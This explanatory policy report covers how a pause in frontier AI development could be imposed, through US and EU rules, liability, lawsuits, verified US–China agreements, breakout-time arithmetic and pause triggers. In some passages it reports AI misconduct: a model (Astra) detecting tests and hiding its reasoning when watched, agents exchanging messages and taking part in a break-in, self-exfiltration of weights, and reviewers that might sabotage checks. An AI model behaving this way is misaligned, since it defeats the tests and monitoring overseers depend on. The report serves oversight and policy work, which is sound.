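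Congress has considered stronger measures without adopting them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. A company that deployed a system without complying would have to pay at least $1 million a day. Anthropic's proposal, which Amodei published with his essay earlier in 2026, covers models above a threshold of computing power. A government agency or authorised private testers would assess them for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds, and the proposal includes protection against political favouritism. By November, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to stop training.

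Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and have stressed the need for regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Bills will lapse if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass them by early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A federal law could weaken state laws by overriding them. thezvi would allow this only on the specific matters that the federal law covers.

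| Measure | Information | Audit | Power to stop release | Power to stop training | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents on demand; serious incidents | The AI Office can evaluate a model | Yes, including withdrawal and recall | No | Right to be heard; EU courts |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, incidents, risks of internal use | None required | No | No | A court decides on any fine |
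| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans; incidents within 72 hours | None required | No | No | A court decides on any fine |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Whatever the certifying body requires | Voluntary certification | No | No | None needed |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | A public list of auditors | Rules for auditors, no duty to hire one | No | No | None needed |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary early access | Voluntary government testing | No | No | None needed |
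| White House Accord | Voluntary | Promised by the signatories | No | No | None needed |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | None required from the developer | None | In effect, by barring foreign users | No | Very limited |
| Amodei's November proposal | Risk assessments, serious incidents | Government or licensed testers | Yes | Yes | A defined procedure, without details |

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

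A regulator without its own inspectors depends on companies and their employees to tell it what has gone wrong. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer whose model copies its own weights out of the company's systems should report it within five days.

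These deadlines run only from when a company recognises an incident, which OpenAI was slow to do in July. The definitions of an incident are also narrow. Most of those in SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. This counts only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A lawyer could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face met none of these conditions. A law meant to give early warning would have to cover near misses, as aviation reporting does.

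Employees may notice a problem before the company admits it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a catastrophic danger, and who report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill, would give similar protection to employees across the United States.

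Outside evaluators are not on California's list of protected recipients, even though they learn much of what they know from staff. OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers in the autumn. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi reports that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but expects them to make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

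### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused, usually if it did not take reasonable care. Some people would rely on it instead of regulation. No official has to decide in advance which models are safe, and the developer, who knows most about the risk, has a financial reason to reduce it. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents. In California, a developer cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. That rule could matter a great deal after an incident like the one in July.

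The main objection to relying on liability is that a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion plans a training run with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, although spending ten times as much would be worthwhile for everyone else. Insurance would not close the gap. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that Anthropic warned in a November filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

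Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a partial remedy in which courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. A company would then pay for the risk it took while it could still afford to. But judges would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen.

Amodei and thezvi both think liability alone is not enough. Another reason is that courts normally award damages after the harm, when a pause would come too late.

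### Lawsuits that ask for a pause

Courts can also issue injunctions, and in late 2026 several plaintiffs asked them to stop AI development before a disaster. On 12 November, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court.

The nonprofits base their case on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition, including unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Athrappully, they argue that the companies violate the state's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. Much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves, whose leaders have spoken publicly about the risk of catastrophe. Private plaintiffs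 can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and the nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023.

The nonprofits want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's most capable current model. The order would also prohibit work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight, as Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* explains. This would be a pause on training, which no American regulator can order. A judge would first have to decide how to compare the capability of two models, which developers themselves disagree about, and would probably need an expert to inspect the companies. The order would not bind developers outside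 the case.

The plaintiffs must also persuade a judge to act on harm that is mostly in the future. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical. Earlier suits raised the same difficulty. In 2023 plaintiffs in a proposed class action over personal data asked a federal court to freeze access to OpenAI's products and stop their development until the company set up an independent council and other safeguards, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. In 2025 a resident of Hawaii asked for an order keeping ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to his article in Today Headline, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The companies will probably make that argument again in San Francisco.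 When the nonprofits filed their complaint, Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately respond.

State governments may have a better chance, because an attorney general usually does not have to show a financial loss. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleging that the company had launched ChatGPT deceptively and ignored warnings about its safety, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users, seeking penalties and an order that would stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Nobody yet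 knows how to prove that, so such an order could last indefinitely.

Other plaintiffs object to developers slowing down. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, filed in September, which claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California had refused to let SpaceX's AI division separate itself from what appears to be the same case. The judge has not decided whether any agreement existed or whether it would be illegal. Until a court decides, developers have a reason to avoid discussing a joint pause with one another, even while other plaintiffs sue them for not stopping.

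## A pause agreed and verified between states

A court in San Francisco or a regulator in Brussels has no authority over a developer in Beijing. To stop everyone from building a dangerous system, states would have to agree on a pause, and each would want proof that the others had stopped. Most work on such agreements is therefore about verification, or how the parties confirm each other's compliance.

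### Three designs

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, includes the full text of a treaty. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can develop it safely.

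The treaty would limit both chips and research. Any cluster with more computing power than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored data centre, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. That training limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. States would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring, such as research on training one model across many small sites. Without the ban on research, better algorithms would gradually allow more capable models to be trained within the limit. People could keep using existing models.

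Scher and his colleagues concede that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, the industry would lose money and sensitive information could leak. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built too early would endanger everyone, whoever built it. They do not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, so they also describe stages that lead up to it.

In 2025, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. It combines limits built into the chips, tracing of chips and their users through the supply chain, and legal controls such as licences and production caps. A built-in limit could restrict training without anyone having to persuade the developer to stop. However, the chips already in data centres were made without such limits, so for years the proposal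 would depend mainly on tracing and legal controls.

The AI Futures Project, whose plan for the United States alone appeared about the same time, published its international plan in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the sequence:

- In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models. People continue to use existing ones.
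- By 2030 most other countries have joined a consortium that oversees AI development.
- From 2030 to 2035 capability rises in stages, up to the level of the best human experts. AI does about 85% of all work by the end of this period.
- From 2035 capability stays at that level while researchers work on alignment.
- In 2040 development towards superintelligence resumes, provided that safety has been confirmed.

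Plan A takes the opposite approach to MIRI's treaty and makes all AI research public, so that governments can see what every developer is doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Secret projects could read the research too. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the plan replies that algorithms spread to secret projects but computing power does not. The plan therefore lets most progress come from adding chips and tightly limits progress in algorithms. Another participant asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms, a problem that MIRI's design also faces.

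The group considered a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment in world politics. It adds that the longer the pause lasted, the greater the chance that somebody would secretly build superintelligence. MIRI's treaty could also last for decades, so it faces both problems.

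Many readers objected that Plan A would need a global surveillance state. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the plan's rules resemble those for prescription drugs such as Xanax. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China stop them at any time. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison is fair for the rules on factories and data centres, which affect few people directly, but it does not cover a ban on research, which would require officials to look into what scientists write and discuss.

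### Verification step by step

An agreement that limits training has to establish where the chips are and what they are doing. The inspectors' work has five steps.

1. **Declaring chips.** Each side lists its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors compare the list with production, sales and customs records. A handful of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, so new ones are fairly easy to follow. Older chips have changed hands, and smuggled ones may have left no records.
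2. **Counting them.** Inspectors visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.
3. **Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors check power, cooling and wiring. Training a frontier model requires very fast connections between large numbers of chips, so the wiring shows what a site could be used for.
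4. **Confirming what the chips are used for.** Inspectors establish whether the chips are serving customers, which the agreement allows, or training a forbidden model.
5. **Finding hidden sites.** Intelligence agencies look for chips that nobody declared, using satellite images, electricity records, financial records and informants.

Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place would send the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The method can show that a chip is still in the right region, but not which building it is in.

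The fourth step is the least developed. Nvidia's chips can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Some can also prove which program is running in a sealed part of the chip, as *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains. That proof does not rule out a second, undeclared program elsewhere in the data centre.

A working paper from MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a way to check a whole data centre without trusting its owner. Devices record the data that passes between the chips, and the operator declares what work produced it. Inspectors rerun a random sample of that work on separate computers and compare the results. They also periodically wipe the chips' memory so that a hidden program cannot stay there.

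Inspectors would need to rerun only a small part of the work. If 1% of the recorded pieces of work were falsely declared, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. This assumes that the record is complete and that rerunning a falsely declared piece always exposes it.

The engineering company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed* that it is building a pilot of such a system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A frontier data centre has many thousands of racks, and a government trying to cheat would put far more effort into defeating the system than an ordinary hacker would. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a writer who says he is no expert, concludes that the tools are not ready. A treaty signed today would probably mean switching data centres off, because inspectors can confirm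 that a building has no power far more easily than they can confirm what its chips are computing. Better tools would let operators switch the data centres back on, which would make a pause much cheaper.

Governments may reject verification methods even when they work. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that inspections gave assurance but also opportunities to spy, and that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Verifying an AI pause raises the same difficulty, because a record detailed enough to prove that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also reveal how its owner's permitted models work.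 Having a sealed machine analyse the records could reduce that exposure, but both sides would have to trust the machine.

### Limits on research

Research is harder to monitor than training because it needs far fewer chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size in the world. Researchers do need larger experiments to learn which ideas still work at scale, and those are easier to detect.

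Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for secret projects, twelve for known AI organisations, five for declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. The three below show how they would work together:

- **Whistleblowers.** Governments set up secure, anonymous channels and pay for information about secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to an informant's family. The weakness is that the method needs an insider who knows about the project and dares to report it.
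- **Automated code review.** An AI system reads the code and experiment records of known developers and tells inspectors only about possible violations, which protects trade secrets. Inspectors have to make sure that it sees all the code. They also have to trust that nobody has tricked the reviewing system and that it is not itself sabotaging the check.
- **Review of training methods.** Developers submit the code for training runs on monitored chips, and inspectors look for new methods that could only have come from forbidden research. A secret project could then not use the world's largest data centres to apply what it had discovered. It could still use its own hidden chips.

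Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so an intelligence agency might notice if some of them disappeared into a secret programme. Criminal penalties would deter many others. Scher guesses that these penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

All of this becomes less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but few experts, and so would have few employees who might inform on it. For this reason, Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem.

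The list also includes polygraphs, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression. An agreement that relied on them would need independent limits on inspectors as well as developers, and it is hard to see who would enforce those limits in China.

### Breakout time

No inspection system will find everything, so a government needs to know how much harm a hidden site could do before anyone discovered it. That depends partly on breakout time, which is how long a party that breaks the agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb.

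Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips to train a forbidden model that requires 10²⁷ FLOP. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum.

1. Together the chips perform 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
2. The training run takes 10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 7.9 years.
3. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to a third each year, a project that begins two years later needs only 10²⁷/9 FLOP. It takes about 0.9 years.

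The government that waits two years finishes its run after 2.9 years, five years earlier than if it had started at once. A site that looks harmless at the beginning of a pause can therefore become dangerous without adding any chips. Estimates of past algorithmic progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the sixtyfold rate the same run, started after two years, would take about 19 hours. These rates come from a time when research was legal and well funded, so an effective ban on research would greatly lengthen breakout time.

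The number of hidden chips matters just as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves a share close to the upper estimate untraced. The scenario's world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, so the estimated range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. With 500,000 hidden chips, the run in the example would take 58 days, even without better algorithms. The AI Futures Project replies that such a project would still be tiny beside the legal ones and would progress slowly. That is reassuring if the danger is being overtaken, but less so if a model of a fixed capability is dangerous by itself.

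### How long an agreement could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) asks how long two rivals would both want to keep a pause. In the model, a follower six months behind the leader advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*. *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 0.132, this gives 1.589/0.132, or about 12 months.

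If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each keeps installing chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so the later the follower starts to cheat, the faster it catches up. The time the leader has to notice and respond therefore shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years.

The second part of the model covers the decision to cheat. As in the earlier table of two developers, each country does best if it advances alone. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, and an open race is worth 1.0 to each. If the other country detects the breakout in time, it restarts its programme and both countries race again.

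Monitoring finds a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance that nobody finds the programme in time is exp(−*mw*), and each country compares two values:

1. Cheating is worth 3.2 × exp(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − exp(−*mw*)) on average.
2. This is no more than the 2.5 from restraint if exp(−*mw*) is at most 1.5/2.2, which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.
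3. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056.
4. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring rate needed | Most that either country will pay for | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
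| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. If both sides also had to do the same amount of safety research, restraint would be worth more and the agreement could hold until month 25.5. A two-month delay in restarting after a discovery would shorten the agreement to 10.9 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up so quickly that no agreement could begin at the original cost.

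Gan does not calculate an end date for Plan A. The paper's examples assume a planned pause of three years, so their dates do not apply to Plan A's five-year pause. Under the paper's test, the time to respond must be long enough throughout the five years for affordable monitoring to deter cheating. Plan A deliberately keeps adding chips during this period, which shortens the time to respond in the model, so it would need monitoring that becomes cheaper or faster over time.

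The values 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0 and the cost of monitoring are all invented, so the shrinking window is a more useful result than any of the dates. The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes it. In the simulation, however, the leader restarts and still reaches the final capability level first. If only finishing first matters, the follower would gain little by cheating.

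Deterrence in this sense is also a low standard, because at the required level of monitoring a secret programme still has a 68% chance of going undetected for long enough to succeed. To keep that chance below 10%, a government would need *m* = ln(10)/12, or 0.19, even at the start of the pause. That is more than three times the level either country would accept in the example. Governments that feared extinction might accept far more monitoring, but that fear can also weaken deterrence. When Gan substitutes the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of risk, a race is so dangerous that at first the leader would not restart even after catching a cheat. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

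### What governments would have to build early

All of these designs depend on conditions that may not last. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another paper from MIRI, identifies 15 ways in which governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they all wanted to. They fall into four groups: governments lose track of chips, dangerous training becomes possible with less computing power, somebody builds a dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible.

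The third group is the hardest to reverse, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run the finished model. The weights of the largest public models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive. A developer that deletes a dangerous model has no way to prove to another country that it kept no copy. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to monitor how people use even small clusters. Barnett therefore wants governments to intervene before anyone trains such a model, including one that is dangerous only because it can automate AI research.

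He recommends that governments begin five things now:

- Track existing AI chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to report their location in order to work. Small customers would mostly rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip production concentrated in a few places, using export controls on manufacturing equipment.
- Pay for research on monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand attack by a state.
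- Require developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers.
- Talk to other governments, above all China's, and exchange information about large data centres and internal progress.

Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips end up. Governments would use them to enforce existing trade rules, but the resulting records would later help inspectors count chips.

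Barnett argues that these measures impose little burden today and that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. The first claim is easier to accept for research and reporting than for the rule that small companies should rent, which would make them more dependent on a few cloud providers. The measures also conflict with one another. Export controls on manufacturing equipment keep production concentrated, but they are one of China's main grievances and give it a reason to build its own supply chain, which American inspectors could not track. There may also be less time left to act than the paper assumes, if METR was right to suspect that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

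### The objection that China would take the lead

The most common objection to a pause, and one that Amodei raises, is that the United States would stop and China would not. This objection applies most directly to a pause by one country. In a verified agreement, both countries stop and the gap between them stays the same. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms-control deal that gives both countries time without fear that the other is racing ahead.

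The objection then becomes that a rival might cheat. How serious that is depends on how well verification works and on what a country loses if its rival does cheat. If a short lead in AI brings lasting dominance, even a small chance of being deceived may be unacceptable. But a country that cheats also endangers itself if the main danger is that neither side can control what it builds, and both then have a stronger reason to comply.

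A leading country may also be able to slow down somewhat on its own. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leader, with more safety research, lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. This assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the probability falls only from 99% to 94%. Slowing down without stopping can even increase the risk. If the leader may use only older models in its research, as one option in the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States alone would require, the probability rises from 80% to 87%. The follower then catches up just when both countries' models are most dangerous. The starting probabilities are also assumptions, but the comparison shows why a domestic rule that seems safe when considered alone may be unsafe when another country is competing.

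Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the longer American lead they favour would give more time to manage the risks and strengthen the American position in negotiations. They also want the government to prepare the diplomacy, so that an agreement is possible if it becomes necessary. China could reasonably see this differently, because an agreement that froze both countries in place would keep it second, after years of American restrictions on the chips it can buy.

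Plan A deals with this by letting companies around the world catch up, which should make it more attractive to Beijing. But it also gives up the lead that critics of a pause most want to protect. War on the Rocks notes that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little incentive to accept even monitoring. An agreement may therefore depend less on inspection technology than on whether American leaders believe that a lead of a few months could become permanent.

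Talks between the US and China are far from any of these designs. AI was at the top of the agenda before President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to expect the two leaders to slow AI, but not to rule it out. After the summit, Reuters reported that Washington had announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement used the name "China–US AI dialogue". China has a separate plan for a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to Semafor.

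A channel for reporting incidents doesn't limit training or give inspectors any access. The next step could be a modest bargain, examined in War on the Rocks, in which each country declares training runs above a certain size and lets the other monitor them, but neither has to stop. Both could then continue to compete with less fear of a surprise. They would also have to declare chips and open data centres to inspectors, which would test much of what a pause would need for verification while a failure would still do fairly little harm.

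## What sets off a pause, and who decides

Any pause, whether between states or inside one company, needs a trigger and someone with the authority to act on it. If the United States and China declared their largest training runs to each other, they would know more about each other's work but still not know when they had to stop. Developers and legislators have used or proposed four kinds of trigger: an incident, a measured threshold, a missing safety case, and the calendar, such as a waiting period that starts automatically with every new model.

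### Four triggers compared

| Trigger | When it acts | Judgement it needs | Who has to prove something | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | After something has gone wrong | Little, once people agree on what happened | Whoever wants to stop, with the event as evidence | The first incident may already be a disaster |
| Measured threshold | Before harm, if the measure tracks the danger | A lot in setting the level, less in reading it | Whoever claims that a model has crossed it | The test misses a danger, or a developer games it |
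| Missing safety case | Before each new stage of work | A great deal, every time | The developer | Reviewers accept weak arguments, or reject all of them |
| Calendar | As soon as a new model exists | Little, except over which models count | Nobody, until the wait ends | The wait runs out whether or not the model is safe |

An incident persuades people because nobody can dismiss it as speculation, and most of OpenAI's halts in 2026 followed one. But it is the latest of the triggers, and it works only once someone understands what has happened. OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages 54 days before the company stopped its hacking tests. An incident trigger can also make companies less willing to look for problems. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, finds this disincentive in rules that only block dangerous deployments. If a model's bad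 behaviour can halt a company's work, the company has a reason to run fewer hacking tests and to keep its models from the public, and outsiders then know less about what the best models can do.

A measured threshold can trigger a pause before anyone is harmed. Every company policy that METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Setting the level is the difficult part. Alaga and Schuett want the threshold to be very high, because pauses are so intrusive that they should be rare, but they also want it to catch every model that could do severe harm. A general measure such as perplexity doesn't show at what point a model becomes dangerous.

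A threshold lets work continue while people are in doubt, whereas a safety case requires the developer to resolve the doubt first. The release of OpenAI's Astra shows how much this difference can matter. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast transcript (Rodriguez), reports that outside testers found Astra detected about half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after the testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI had favourable results from its own tests, but a strict safety-case rule would have required it to answer the testers' doubts before the release.

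Westover objects that such a rule would often take effect too late. If auditors review only the deployment of a model, the company can build a very dangerous one before anyone objects, and someone could steal it or the methods behind it. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, without knowing how well the brakes work. OpenAI's September proposal addresses part of this objection, because it requires a safety case during training and covers the security of the research systems.

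His other objection is harder to meet. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on loose judgements while companies press them to approve. The reviewers might let dangerous work continue with official approval, favour one company over another, or hold everyone back for too long.

A fixed waiting period avoids most of these arguments, but it takes no account of how dangerous a model is. Westover would prefer to make companies wait six months before using a new model in AI research, or to cap the computing power that goes into such research. He also thinks that slowing down now would make later agreements easier, because rivals have little reason to believe a company that only promises to stop when things become dangerous.

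A rule could combine these triggers, using each where it works best. A waiting period would begin automatically, a failed test or an unconvincing safety case would extend it, and a serious incident would stop work at any time. Amodei's November proposal includes several of these parts.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Even an accurate test gives many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 2% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 models:

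1. 20 are dangerous. The test catches 18 of them and misses 2.
2. 980 are safe. The test flags 49 of them.
3. There are 18 + 49 = 67 alarms, of which 18/67, or about 27%, are real.

If every alarm leads to a pause, developers pay for 67 pauses and avert the harm from 18 dangerous models. The policy is worth its cost if the harm averted by stopping one dangerous model exceeds 67/18, or about 3.7, times the cost of a pause. The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous models are:

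| Share of models that are dangerous | Alarms per 1,000 models | Share of alarms that are real | Dangerous models missed | Harm averted must exceed the cost of a pause by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.9 | 1.8% | 0.1 | 56.5 times |
| 0.5% | 54.3 | 8.3% | 0.5 | 12.1 times |
| 2% | 67 | 27% | 2 | 3.7 times |
| 10% | 135 | 67% | 10 | 1.5 times |

Two people can therefore accept the same test result and disagree about whether to stop, because they started with different beliefs about the danger. A pause could be justified even in the top row. A $5 billion pause would have to avert about $283 billion of damage to be worthwhile, and Amodei fears that a group of agents could hijack the internet and cause damage on that scale.

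A second test that was just as accurate, with errors independent of the first test's, would confirm 16.2 of the 18 real alarms and only 2.45 of the 49 false ones, so about 87% of the confirmed alarms would be real. A sensible rule might impose a short pause after one alarm and a long one after two. However, requiring both alarms would miss 3.8 dangerous models instead of 2, and it is hard to make the errors independent if the model can recognise both tests.

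A single test is also much weaker if models can recognise it. Suppose dangerous models detect half of all tests, roughly the rate that Rodriguez gives for Astra, and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches 9 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 18, while the 49 false alarms remain. Only 16% of alarms come from dangerous models, and more than half of the dangerous models pass.

The same arithmetic shows the drawback of putting the burden of proof on the developer. If reviewers of safety cases rejected 99% of dangerous models but also 60% of safe ones, they would stop 19.8 dangerous models and 588 safe ones. To justify the pauses, stopping each dangerous model would have to prevent about 31 times as much harm as a pause causes. That could still be worthwhile if the danger were extinction, but not if the worst outcome were a week of website outages.

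The calculation leaves out several things:

- A pause may avert only part of the harm. If a rival builds a similar model anyway and half the damage still happens, the total harm at stake has to be about 7.4 times the cost instead of 3.7.
- People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. The newsletter AI Snake Oil describes a program from the health-software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had looked accurate in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.
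- Developers can make pauses cheaper by preparing for them. Alaga and Schuett suggest lining up other projects for the idle computing power and not promising customers a release date.

The first column of the table also has a deeper problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. *At a glance*, an index of their newsletter essays, calls such numbers speculation that passes for measurement. This is a good reason not to trust any single row. But a government that allows development to continue is also acting on a belief about the risk, even if it never states a number.

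### Who should decide

| Decision-maker | Speed | Knowledge of the model | Conflict of interest | Likeliest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Minutes to days | Best | Strong: stopping costs them money and position | Carrying on when they should stop |
| Company board | Days to weeks | Mostly from the executives | Weaker, but still tied to the company | Approving whatever management wants |
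| Government agency | Hours, if it already has the power | Poor without its own inspectors | Political more than commercial | Punishing or favouring one company |
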